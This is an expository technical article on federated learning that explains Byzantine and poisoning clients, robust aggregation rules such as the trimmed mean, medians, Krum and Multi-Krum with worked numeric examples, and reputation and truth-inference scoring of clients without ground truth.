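# Judging clients in federated learning without ground truth: robust aggregation, reputation and the honest-majority assumption

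## How a server combines updates from clients it cannot inspect

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own private data and sends the result to a central server, which merges the results into a shared model without receiving the data. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the algorithm from which most later work starts. The method was designed with phones in mind. What people type and photograph would make excellent training data, but there is good reason not to copy it into a data centre because it includes passwords and private messages.

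Some clients may be faulty or hostile, and the server cannot check their work beyond looking at the updates they send. Robust aggregation tries to combine these updates so that a few bad ones cannot upset the result, while reputation systems keep a running estimate of how far each client deserves trust. Both usually rely on the assumption that most clients are honest.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$, the server holds the model's current parameters, a long vector $w_t$. It selects a set $S$ of clients and sends them $w_t$. A phone is typically available for selection only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection.

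Each client then trains locally by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of its own examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on that batch grows fastest), and moves the parameters a short step the opposite way. Client $k$ repeats this, often for several passes over its data, to produce its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$. It uploads either this version or its update, the difference $u_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.

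Finally the server takes a weighted average. If client $k$ trained on $m_k$ examples, and the selected clients together on $m$, the new model is

$$w_{t+1} \;=\; \sum_{k \in S} \frac{m_k}{m}\, w_{t+1}^k \;=\; w_t + \sum_{k \in S} \frac{m_k}{m}\, u_k .$$

The two forms agree because the weights add up to one. McMahan and colleagues called this procedure Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. In the simplest case, every client makes a single gradient step on all its data, and the server's update equals one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. Clients can also train for longer between rounds, which saves communication, the scarce resource on a phone network. In their experiments, FedAvg with longer local training needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the single-step version.

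Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not always give a usable network. McMahan and colleagues averaged two models for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on a different 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either of them. The broadcast at the start of each round gives all clients that common starting point.

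*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a typical phone application trains for 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices per round drawn from a population of a million or more. It calls this the cross-device setting. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations, and most take part in every round.

### Present uses

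Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has used federated learning for years. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) counted more than thirty Gboard language models that Google had trained this way and launched with formal privacy guarantees. They also listed production systems at Apple and Meta.

Gboard has since moved away from the round described above. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new production system in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it. Training runs on servers inside trusted execution environments, which are hardware enclaves that block the operator's access and let outsiders verify which programs may process the data. For a Japanese language model, the old system drew on 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones over 38 days, whereas the new one gathered 17.8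 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

Daly and colleagues also mention federated systems that train on medical records from several hospitals or learn to detect fraud from data held by several banks. In such cross-silo projects, a bad client is a named institution, which affects what the server can do about it.

### What the server has no way to check

In the classic round, the server receives one vector per client, perhaps with millions of entries. To check whether client $k$ computed its vector correctly, the server would have to repeat the training on client $k$'s data, which it does not have. There is also no single correct vector that all clients should have sent, because the correct update depends on each client's data. The server cannot verify the weight $m_k$ either, because it cannot see the client's examples to count them.

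A federated learning server cannot guard against untrustworthy clients by giving several of them the same job and comparing the answers, an old method in distributed computing, because no two clients hold the same data. Avent and colleagues note that defences based on redundancy generally assume the server can read the data or shuffle them among the machines.

A server with a good labelled test set could apply each update and measure whether the model improves, but often it has no such set. Federated learning is most attractive where the data in the data centre are a poor substitute for the data on the devices. McMahan and colleagues give the example that people do not write chat messages in the style of Wikipedia. A test set of encyclopaedia articles would therefore measure performance on the wrong task. Engineers do evaluate a trained model before they release it, sometimes on standard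 datasets and sometimes on clients that took no part in the training, but this tests the merged model and cannot identify which client is responsible for a poor result.

Small mistakes can be hard to detect when the server cannot see the clients' data. If a bug in an app inverts the pixels of every image before training, an engineer with access to the images would spot it in a minute, but the server receives only a vector of ordinary-looking numbers.

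Two features of real deployments further limit what the server can learn about clients. The first is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that many systems use because individual updates can leak private information about the data behind them. It reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, which therefore cannot compare one client with another. Avent and colleagues report a way to approximate one robust rule, the geometric median, with a few such sums, but in 2019 they considered it unclear which rules could work under secure aggregation in general. The second feature is anonymity. In the cross-device setting, the server has no lasting identifier for a phone, and the phone may take part only once in a whole training task, so the server cannot build a reputation for it.

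### Kinds of bad client

The theory deals mostly with Byzantine clients, which may send any vector in any round. The term comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine fault can make a machine output anything. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual formal definition, in which up to $f$ of the $n$ clients (called "workers" in the paper) are Byzantine. These $f$ clients know the server's rule and every vector that the others send, and they can cooperate. The definition doesn't require malice, so a stalled process that sends garbage is also Byzantine.

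This is a worst-case notion, and deliberately so, since a guarantee that holds against arbitrary vectors holds against every milder fault. The milder faults are probably more common:

- A noisy client means well but has poor inputs or a poor connection. Avent and colleagues give the case of a low-resolution camera whose pictures the software has scaled up.
- A client with wrong labels trains correctly on incorrect answers, for instance because its user tapped "not relevant" by accident. Noisy clients and clients with accidental mislabelling are both unreliable, in the sense that their updates are poor without any intent to harm.
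- A free-rider wants the finished model without contributing to it. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, show that the simplest way is to send the received parameters back unchanged. Simple checks catch this, so a more careful free-rider adds random changes that resemble training.
- An honest client with unusual data does everything right and still sends an update unlike the others. Someone who types in a minority language is an obvious example.

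Free-riders are unusual because they benefit if the model turns out well. A free-rider that returns the model unchanged sends an update of zero, and one zero among ten equally weighted updates makes the server's step a tenth shorter without changing its direction. Fraboni and colleagues prove convergence to the model of the participants who do the work. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes free-riders that have data and computing power but withhold them from those that have neither. The latter typically send plain random noise, which does more damage because it lowers the model's accuracy.

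A Sybil is one of several client identities controlled by a single attacker. The term describes who controls the client, so a Sybil may send any of the vectors above. Sybils matter because they let one attacker count as many clients.

Honest clients with unusual data make judging hard. An update that points away from the rest may come from an attacker, a phone with scrambled labels, or the only Welsh speaker in the sample. Avent and colleagues warn that rules which discard updates far from the median can mistake updates from users like the Welsh speaker for noise. Differences in data between honest clients, which researchers call heterogeneity, limit every method that treats deviation as evidence of a fault.

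### Bad data and arbitrary vectors

An attacker can corrupt a client's contribution at two points. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples and lets the normal training program run on them. The simplest form is label flipping. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes users who relabel all their apples as bananas, so that the trained model makes the same error. In model update poisoning, the attacker ignores the training program and writes the update vector directly.

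Training on a poisoned dataset produces an update vector, and an attacker who can send any vector could send that one directly. Data poisoning is therefore a special case of update poisoning, and a defence that withstands arbitrary vectors also withstands poisoned data. The converse seems doubtful, since many vectors may not result from training on any dataset. Avent and colleagues conjectured that update poisoning is provably the stronger attack, but knew of no formal statement of this.

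Data poisoning is the weaker attack, but it may be the bigger practical worry. Anyone can feed an app bad data, while tampering with its outgoing messages takes some skill, so far more clients may be able to poison data. The Byzantine model may then overstate what each bad client can do, and a defence designed for poisoned data could work better than one designed for arbitrary updates. Google's new Gboard system also makes poisoned data the more relevant threat, because training runs on the server. A hostile phone can upload bad text but cannot submit a vector of its own choosing.

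### One client can steer an average anywhere

FedAvg has no protection against a client that writes its own vector. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights, and the proof takes two lines. Let the clients send $V_1, \dots, V_n$, and let the server compute

$$F = \lambda_1 V_1 + \lambda_2 V_2 + \dots + \lambda_n V_n ,$$

where none of the weights $\lambda_i$ is zero. (In FedAvg, $\lambda_i = m_i/m$.) Suppose client $n$ is Byzantine, and let $U$ be any vector whatsoever. The client sends

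$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Bigl( U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i \Bigr).$$

Multiplied by $\lambda_n$ and added to the honest terms, this cancels them and leaves $F = U$.

Suppose five clients with equal weights each send a one-dimensional update. The four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, which add up to 4. The attacker wants an average of −10, so it sends $5 \times (-10) - 4 = -54$. The server computes $(4 - 54)/5 = -10$, and the model moves by −10 instead of about +1.

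The attacker knows what the other clients sent, which is a strong assumption because a real client would have to intercept their uploads before sending its own. But it needs that knowledge only to hit the target exactly. If the honest updates had added up to 3.5 or 4.5, the same −54 would have produced an average of −10.1 or −9.9. A broken machine that sends a million, without knowing the other updates or aiming for a target, drags the average to about 200,000.

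Smaller weights do not help either. If the server cuts client $n$'s weight to a thousandth, the client can send a correspondingly longer vector. Only a weight of zero excludes the client, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that the server would then need a way to detect which client is Byzantine. Using reputation to reduce a suspect's weight before the round's updates arrive therefore gives no guarantee on its own, and the aggregation rule has to respond to the vectors themselves.

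### Limiting the update or judging the sender

One response is to change the aggregation rule, the function that combines many updates into one. If the server in the example takes the median, the middle value of −54, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, it gets 1.0, and it would get the same result if the attacker sent minus a billion. The server can also clip, which means shrinking any update longer than some limit. With a limit of 2, the attacker's −54 becomes −2 and the average is 0.4, which is too small but has the right sign. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, selects a single update that lies close to many others. A rule is robust if its output stays near the honest average when a bounded number of updates are arbitrary. It doesn't need to identify anyone or remember earlier rounds, so it suits anonymous phones.

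The other response is to judge the sender. The server gives each client a credibility score for the current round, based on how far it trusts that client's update, and uses the score to weight the update or discard it. If the server carries the score forward and revises it after each round, the client acquires a reputation. Zhang and colleagues likewise list robust aggregation and the detection of Byzantine clients as separate families of defence, with hybrids between them. Reputation can help expose a client whose updates lean slightly the same way every time, which may look harmless in any single round but suspicious after fifty. However, the server must recognise its clients when they return, which is realistic for twelve hospitals but mostly not for twelve million phones. A mistaken judgement also lasts longer, and honest clients with unusual data are the most likely to be misjudged.

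A server needs a reference to judge whether an update is unusual, whether it uses a median or a credibility score. Without trusted data, it has few other options and usually compares each update with those from other clients.

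## Aggregation rules that use the other clients as the reference

Suppose seven clients each send a one-number update. Five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.04, and two Byzantine clients both send −10. The plain mean of all seven is about −2.11, so the model moves backwards. The server can't tell which updates are honest, so a robust aggregation rule has to get close to 1.04 using only the seven numbers.

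Below, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the updates, each a vector with $d$ coordinates, and $f$ is the number of Byzantine clients the server prepares for. In the example $n = 7$ and $f = 2$.

### Sorting the values in each coordinate

The coordinate-wise median handles each coordinate separately. For coordinate $k$, the server sorts the $n$ values it received and takes the middle one:

$$F(x_1,\dots,x_n)_k = \operatorname{median}\{(x_1)_k,\dots,(x_n)_k\}.$$

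In the example, the sorted list is −10, −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, and the fourth value is 1.0. The server does not need to know $f$.

The trimmed mean drops the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. If $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ are the sorted values in one coordinate, the output there is

$$\frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f} x_{(j)} .$$

With $f = 2$ this leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, whose mean is about 0.97. The server discards the honest 1.1 and 1.2 along with the two attacks because an attack could come from either side.

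The trimmed mean requires an upper bound $f$ on the number of Byzantine clients. If the server sets $f = 1$ in the example, one −10 remains after trimming and the output is −1.2. If it sets $f = 3$, only the middle value remains, so the output is the median. Overestimating $f$ is safer than underestimating it, but it discards more honest clients' values.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy each rule gives up. They assume that every client holds $s$ examples from the same distribution and that a share $\alpha = f/n$ of the clients is Byzantine. For well-behaved (strongly convex) problems, the trimmed mean brings the model within roughly

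$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}}$$

of the best parameters, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on $d$. The second term is the ordinary sampling error from $sn$ examples, and the first is the price of the Byzantine clients. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than this in its dependence on $\alpha$, $s$ and $n$.

The median has an additional error of about $1/s$, where $s$ is the number of examples per client, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. With 1,000 clients holding 10 examples each, this error is 0.1 and the sampling error is 0.01, so the median looks like a poor choice for phones with little data. With 1,000 examples per client, the two errors are equal. But the median's guarantee also holds for gradients with heavier tails.

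In one experiment, Yin and colleagues split handwritten digits at random among 40 simulated machines. Two machines trained on false labels, with each digit $y$ replaced by $9-y$. With plain averaging, a simple classifier (logistic regression) reached 88.0% accuracy when there were no bad machines and 76.8% when there were two. With the two bad machines, the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. The test was easy in one respect, since the random split made the honest machines' data nearly alike. But averaging lost eleven points even though the bad machines sent no extreme values.

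### The point nearest to all updates

The geometric median treats each update as a whole vector. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$F(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \arg\min_{y}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert y - x_i\rVert .$$

The geometric median is the point that minimises the sum of distances to the updates. Every update pulls on it with the same strength at any distance, whereas the ordinary mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so updates further away pull on it harder. In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the example gives 1.0 again. The server does not need $f$ for this rule either.

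The two medians can differ a lot in higher dimensions. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each coordinate has two zeros and a one, so the coordinate-wise median is the zero vector and the model doesn't change, even though every client sent a nonzero update. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean. Updates like these seem likely when different clients' data affect different parameters.

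The geometric median has no closed formula, so the server has to approximate it. The usual method computes a weighted average of the updates, gives each update a new weight inversely proportional to its distance from that average, and repeats. Each step is a weighted sum, so a server can run the method under secure aggregation.

### Krum

Another approach is to pick one of the submitted updates. The obvious choice is the one with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding clients can defeat this rule. In the example, suppose one attacker sends −65.2 and the other sends −10. The first attacker's update pulls the mean of all seven updates to exactly −10. The mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the updates, so the server picks the second attacker's update.

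The server could instead search for the most tightly packed group of $n-f$ updates. That resists the trick, but with 100 clients and $f = 10$ there are about 17 trillion groups to check.

Krum, which takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire, is a cheap compromise. It compares each update only with its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours. If $N_i$ is that set of neighbours for update $i$, its score is

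$$s(i) = \sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 ,$$

and the server outputs the update with the lowest score. With $n=7$ and $f=2$, each update has three neighbours:

| Update | Squared distances to its three nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (both) | 0, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.09 |
| −10 (both) | 0, 118.81, 121 | 239.81 |

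Krum picks 1.0. The distance between the two attackers is zero, but each attacker's score also includes the distances to its two nearest honest clients. Krum also picks 1.0 when the attackers send −65.2 and −10, because −65.2 is too far away to affect any honest client's score.

The server therefore needs a reasonably accurate estimate of $f$. If it set $f = 4$ in the example, it would score each update against only its nearest neighbour, and the two −10s would tie with the two 1.0s at zero. Blanchard and colleagues require $2f+2<n$, which ensures that every update has at least one honest neighbour.

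Krum may still select a Byzantine update, but only if it scores no worse than every honest one, which forces it to lie near honest updates. Blanchard and colleagues use this to prove that the output points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient. The proof assumes that the true gradient is long compared with the typical error of an honest client's estimate. This is a demanding condition, since for $n=10$ and $f=3$ the gradient must be about nine times as long as that error. Larger batches help by making honest estimates more accurate, but gradients shrink as training approaches a good model. The proof therefore guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the error surface is nearly flat.

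### Multi-Krum

Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest. To use more of them, Blanchard and colleagues proposed running Krum repeatedly, removing the selected update each time, until the server has $m$ updates to average. This multiplies the computation by $m$, and the clients remaining before each pick must still satisfy the condition on $f$. With seven clients and $f=2$, the six left after the first pick don't satisfy it, so the server can't make a second.

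They also mentioned a cheaper version, in which the server computes the scores once and averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, but they left its robustness unproved. This version is what Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, call Multi-Krum:

$$F_m(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in S_m} x_i ,$$

where $S_m$ holds the $m$ lowest-scoring clients. In the example, $m=3$ averages 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 to about 1.03. With $m = n-f = 5$, the server averages exactly the five honest updates and gets 1.04.

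The table compares the rules. The running times come from *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) and leave out constant factors.

| Rule | What serves as reference | Does the server need $f$? | Cost | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | The middle value in each coordinate | No | $dn$ | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | The middle $n-2f$ values in each coordinate | Yes, or an upper bound | $dn\log n$ | 0.97 |
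| Geometric median | The point nearest to all updates in total | No | $dn + d/\epsilon^2$ for accuracy $\epsilon$ | 1.0 |
| Krum | Each update's $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours | Yes | $dn^2$ | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum ($m=5$) | The same neighbours | Yes, and also $m$ | $dn^2$ | 1.04 |

Krum measures the distance between every pair of client updates, so its computation grows with the square of the number of clients. This hardly matters for twelve hospitals, but 5,000 phones require about 12.5 million distances per round between vectors that may have millions of entries.

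### Measuring robustness with one number

Every rule in the table does well on the example, but an attacker would choose a harder one. Allouah and colleagues define a worst-case measure that applies to all of them. Let $S$ be any set of $n-f$ clients and $\bar{x}_S$ the mean of their updates. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for all possible updates and every such set,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2 .$$

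The left side is the squared error of the output if $S$ is the honest group. The sum on the right, divided by $n-f$, is the variance within $S$. A small $\kappa$ means attackers can move the output only a little relative to how much the honest clients disagree.

The condition covers every set because the server does not know which clients are honest. It is less strict than it sounds, because the sets that contain attackers have a large variance, which makes their bound loose. In the example, the set −10, −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 has a mean of −3.42 and a variance of about 28.9. Krum's output of 1.0 is 4.42 away from that mean, and a $\kappa$ of 0.68 is enough to allow this distance.

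For the honest five the variance is only 0.0104. Allouah and colleagues prove that Krum is $(f,\kappa)$-robust with

$$\kappa = 6\Bigl(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\Bigr),$$

which is 10 for $n=7$ and $f=2$. The squared error is then at most 0.104, so whatever the two attackers send, Krum's output stays within about 0.32 of the honest mean. In the example it was off by 0.04. The bound still leaves attackers some room to bias the result within the honest clients' normal spread.

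The coefficient $\kappa$ also appears in the guarantee for training. Allouah and colleagues show that gradient descent with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule reaches a model at which the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient is at most $4\kappa G^2$, plus a term that shrinks with more rounds. Here $G^2$ bounds the variance between the honest clients' gradients. Longer training does not reduce the first term, so a larger $\kappa$ weakens the final guarantee unless the honest clients have identical data.

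For the trimmed mean they prove $\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\bigl(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\bigr)$, and for both medians $\kappa = 4\bigl(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\bigr)^2$. They also prove that no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $\frac{f}{n-2f}$. With ten clients the formulas give:

| $f$ | Limit for any rule | Trimmed mean | Either median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 8 |
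| 3 | 0.75 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 36 | 36 | 18 |

Krum's coefficient rises from 10.5 at $f=3$ to 18 at $f=4$. The bound on the error, measured as a distance, grows from about 3.2 to 4.2 times the honest clients' standard deviation. At $f=5$ the denominator $n-2f$ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds, and no rule can have one once half the clients are Byzantine.

The figure of 18 is for a slightly altered Krum. Allouah and colleagues score each update against its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself, so each update has one more neighbour than in the original. Their proof holds for any $f$ below $n/2$. The original Krum requires $2f+2<n$, which rules out $f=4$ with ten clients.

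The limit holds for any rule because the same updates can come from different honest groups, and the rule cannot tell which. Suppose seven of ten clients send 0 and three send 1, with $f=3$. If the seven clients sending 0 are the honest group, they agree perfectly, so a robust rule must output exactly 0. But if the three clients sending 1 are honest and the attackers are among those sending 0, the honest mean is 3/7, and the output misses it.

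The table also shows that the trimmed mean performs far better than the other rules when $f$ is small. Suppose there are eleven clients, one of them Byzantine, and the ten honest ones split evenly between −1 and +1, so their mean is 0. If the attacker sends +1, there are six +1s and five −1s, and both medians and Krum output +1. The trimmed mean removes one value from each end and averages the remaining five +1s and four −1s, which gives 0.11. When honest clients disagree, a single attacker can shift a rule that outputs one typical value much more than a rule that averages many values.

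None of these formulas contains the dimension $d$, which may make them look better than they are. The variance in the definition sums the disagreement over all coordinates, so it usually grows with the size of the model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) makes the dependence on $d$ explicit, assuming only that the honest updates have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in any one direction. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean then cannot guarantee an error below about $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha d}$, whereas the best possible rule achieves $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha}$. For a model with a million parameters, the first error is a thousand times larger.

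### The 2026 result on Multi-Krum

In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. Until then it had no proven $\kappa$, although they cite many papers that prefer it to Krum in practice.

A rule that is $(f,10)$-robust is also $(f,20)$-robust, so a large published $\kappa$ may reflect a loose proof as much as a weak rule. They therefore define the robustness coefficient $\kappa^\star$ as the largest ratio of squared error to variance over all possible updates and all sets $S$. Every rule then has exactly one coefficient, and any valid $\kappa$ is an upper bound on it. They call this "an" rather than "the" optimal notion of robustness because closeness to the honest mean is only one thing a user might want.

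For Multi-Krum with $m$ selected updates, where $m \le n-f$, they prove

$$\kappa^\star_m \;\le\; \frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left\{(1+\sqrt2)^2,\ \Bigl(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt m}+\frac{f}{m}\Bigr)^{2}\right\}.$$

The proof first bounds the average score of the selected updates. These updates have the lowest scores, so their average cannot exceed the honest group's, which is at most twice the honest variance when each score is divided by the number of neighbours. Next, any update's $n-f$ nearest neighbours include at least $n-2f$ honest ones, so an update with a low score must lie fairly close to the honest mean. These two steps give the first term in the braces. The second term comes from the limit on Byzantine updates: at most $f$ of the $m$ selected updates can be Byzantine, so their combined weight falls as $m$ grows.

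With $m=1$ the formula covers Krum and replaces the factor 6 with about 5.83, which lowers the bound slightly, from 10.5 to 10.2 for $n=10$ and $f=3$. Averaging lowers it more, from 6.56 for Krum to 2.62 for Multi-Krum with $m=90$ when there are 100 clients and $f=10$. When Byzantine clients are rare, the bound starts to fall once $m$ passes about 17% of the clients.

Bareilles and colleagues also construct bad cases, which give lower bounds. In one case for Multi-Krum with ten clients and $f=3$, three honest clients send −1 and four send 0, so the honest mean is −0.43. The three attackers send 0.99, which is slightly closer to 0 than −1 is, so Multi-Krum with $m=7$ keeps the attackers and drops the three honest clients that sent −1. It outputs +0.42, which has the wrong sign.

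In general, this construction shows that $\kappa^\star$ for Multi-Krum with $m=n-f$ is at least $4f/(n-2f)$ when $n>3f$. For 100 clients and $f=10$, Multi-Krum's true coefficient therefore lies between 0.5 and 2.62, while Krum's lies between 1.20 and 6.56. The paper proves a better guarantee for Multi-Krum, which fits what practitioners report, but because the ranges overlap, it does not prove that Multi-Krum is more robust than Krum.

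For the same 100 clients, Krum's coefficient is at least 1.20 by the new lower bound, while the trimmed mean's is at most 0.84 by the formula of Allouah and colleagues. By this measure, the trimmed mean is more robust than Krum when a tenth of the clients are Byzantine. How it compares with Multi-Krum is unknown. Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and the two medians.

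### No suspects and no memory

All these rules return only a vector, with no judgment about any client. The coordinate-wise median of million-parameter updates may take its first entry from one client and its second from another, so it doesn't accept or reject any client. The trimmed mean may discard a client's value in one coordinate and keep its value in the next.

Krum and Multi-Krum select whole updates, but they can leave out honest clients, so being left out is not a good reason to suspect a client. In the example, Krum leaves out six clients, four of them honest. Multi-Krum with $m=n-f$ leaves out $f$ clients in every round, even when all clients are honest.

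The rules also use no information from earlier rounds. A client that has sent −10 for 500 rounds starts round 501 with the same standing as one that has been right in all 500. Krum computes a score for every client but discards the scores after using them to choose the round's update.

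## Scoring a client by its agreement with the consensus

The server can weight every update by its credibility score, so that an update with half the score of another counts half as much, whereas Krum uses scores only to select updates.

### Agreement, correctness and usefulness

A credibility score might measure agreement (how close the client's update is to those of other clients), correctness (whether the client ran the prescribed training on sound data) or usefulness (how much the update improves the model). The server can observe only agreement, because it would need the client's data to check correctness and test examples to check usefulness.

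An update can be correct, useful or in agreement with other clients' updates without being all three. The Welsh speaker's update is correct and probably useful, but it doesn't agree with any other client's. A client that copies another's update agrees with it perfectly but adds nothing. Clients that share a labelling error agree with each other but make the model worse.

The standard ways of measuring a client's usefulness need data. The simplest, leave-one-out, scores client $k$ by $U(\text{all clients}) - U(\text{all except } k)$, where $U$ is the merged model's accuracy on a validation set. *Towards Fair, Robust and Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score meant to work without a validation set. It multiplies each client's distance from an estimated consensus by the client's weight, and counts a smaller product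 as a larger contribution. But in the version used to score performance, the weight is inversely proportional to the distance, so the product, and therefore the contribution, is the same for every client.

In *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference*, Kirilenko, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) test agreement and usefulness separately. One version of their method scores a client by how its update compares with the coordinate-wise median. Another scores it by the change in the model's error on a small server dataset with ten examples per class. For the tests, they added noise to the training images of 30% of the clients. On photographs of everyday objects, the usefulness version did best, with 82.7% accuracy against 78.1% for the best existing method. On skin-lesion images, the agreement version did best, with 62.0% against 53.5%. Agreement can therefore be good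 evidence, at least against clients whose data are merely noisy.

### Truth inference

Scoring clients by agreement is circular because the server needs the right update to work out which clients are reliable, and it needs to know which clients are reliable to work out the right update. Statisticians met the same problem in medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate the error rates of people who compile patient records when nobody knows the patients' true responses.

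Their solution alternates between the two unknowns. *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, Toloka's manual page for a current implementation, describes the two steps. The program first estimates how probable each answer is, given the workers' responses and their assumed error rates. It then re-estimates each worker's error rates from those probabilities and repeats both steps.

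This family of methods, known as truth inference, became a standard tool in crowdsourcing, where a company gives the same small task to several online workers and combines their answers. In *RobustFed*, Tahmasebian, Lou and Xiong (2021) applied it to federated learning by treating each client as a worker and each model parameter as a task. They focused mainly on the cross-silo setting.

### RobustFed step by step

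Let $x_i$ be client $i$'s update, $y$ the server's estimate of the right update and $r_i$ the reliability of client $i$. In each round, the server proceeds as follows:

1. It sets $y$ to the coordinate-wise median.
2. It adds up each client's distances from $y$ over all coordinates. If this total is $D_i$, the client's reliability is
$$r_i = -\log\frac{D_i}{\sum_j D_j}.$$
3. It recomputes the estimate as the weighted average $y = \sum_i r_i x_i / \sum_i r_i$.
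4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.
5. It adds the clients' updates to the model, weighted by reliability and by amount of data.

An extended version, RobustFed+, removes outliers before the last step. It keeps only clients whose reliability is within one standard deviation of the median, so it drops clients with very high scores as well as those with very low ones.

Tahmasebian and colleagues illustrate truth inference with three workers who each estimate five quantities. The last column shows what happens if worker 2 copies worker 3, a case they do not consider.

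| Task | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | True value | Plain average | Truth inference | If worker 2 copies worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.90 | 1.72 | 1.77 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.61 | 1.85 | 1.62 | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 1.74 | 1.72 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 1.70 | 1.74 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 1.71 | 1.76 | 1.72 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.85 | 1.73 | 1.76 | 1.72 | 1.85 |

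The medians are 1.72, 1.62, 1.72, 1.72 and 1.72. Worker 1's distances from them add up to 0.02, worker 2's to 0.06 and worker 3's to 0.74. Worker 3 accounts for 90% of the total distance, so it gets a reliability of 0.10, while workers 1 and 2 get 3.71 and 2.61. In the next weighted average, worker 3 has less than 2% of the weight.

On task 1, the two accurate workers move the estimate from the average of 1.77 to the true value of 1.72. (The published estimates are identical to worker 1's answers. The weighted average in step 3 gives 1.71 for task 1.) The method identifies the inaccurate worker without using any true values.

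If worker 2 now copies worker 3, the copied answer becomes the median for every task, so workers 2 and 3 are at distance zero from the median and worker 1 accounts for the whole distance. Worker 1's reliability is $-\log 1 = 0$. The other two get infinite reliability, which a program would have to cap at some large number. The estimate for task 1 becomes 1.90, further from the truth than the plain average of 1.84. Pruning doesn't change this result, because it removes worker 1.

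### Why the reliabilities need a constraint

RobustFed looks for the estimate and the reliabilities that minimise the weighted distance $\sum_i r_i D_i$. Without a further condition, the problem has a useless solution, because setting every reliability to zero makes the sum zero whatever the estimate is.

Requiring the reliabilities to add up to one prevents this, but the objective is then minimized by giving the closest client a reliability of one and every other client zero, so the server uses only one client. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) has the server learn the weights together with the model. It adds a cap on each client's weight, so the server has to use several clients, and limits how many clients can have nonzero weight, so the server has to exclude some.

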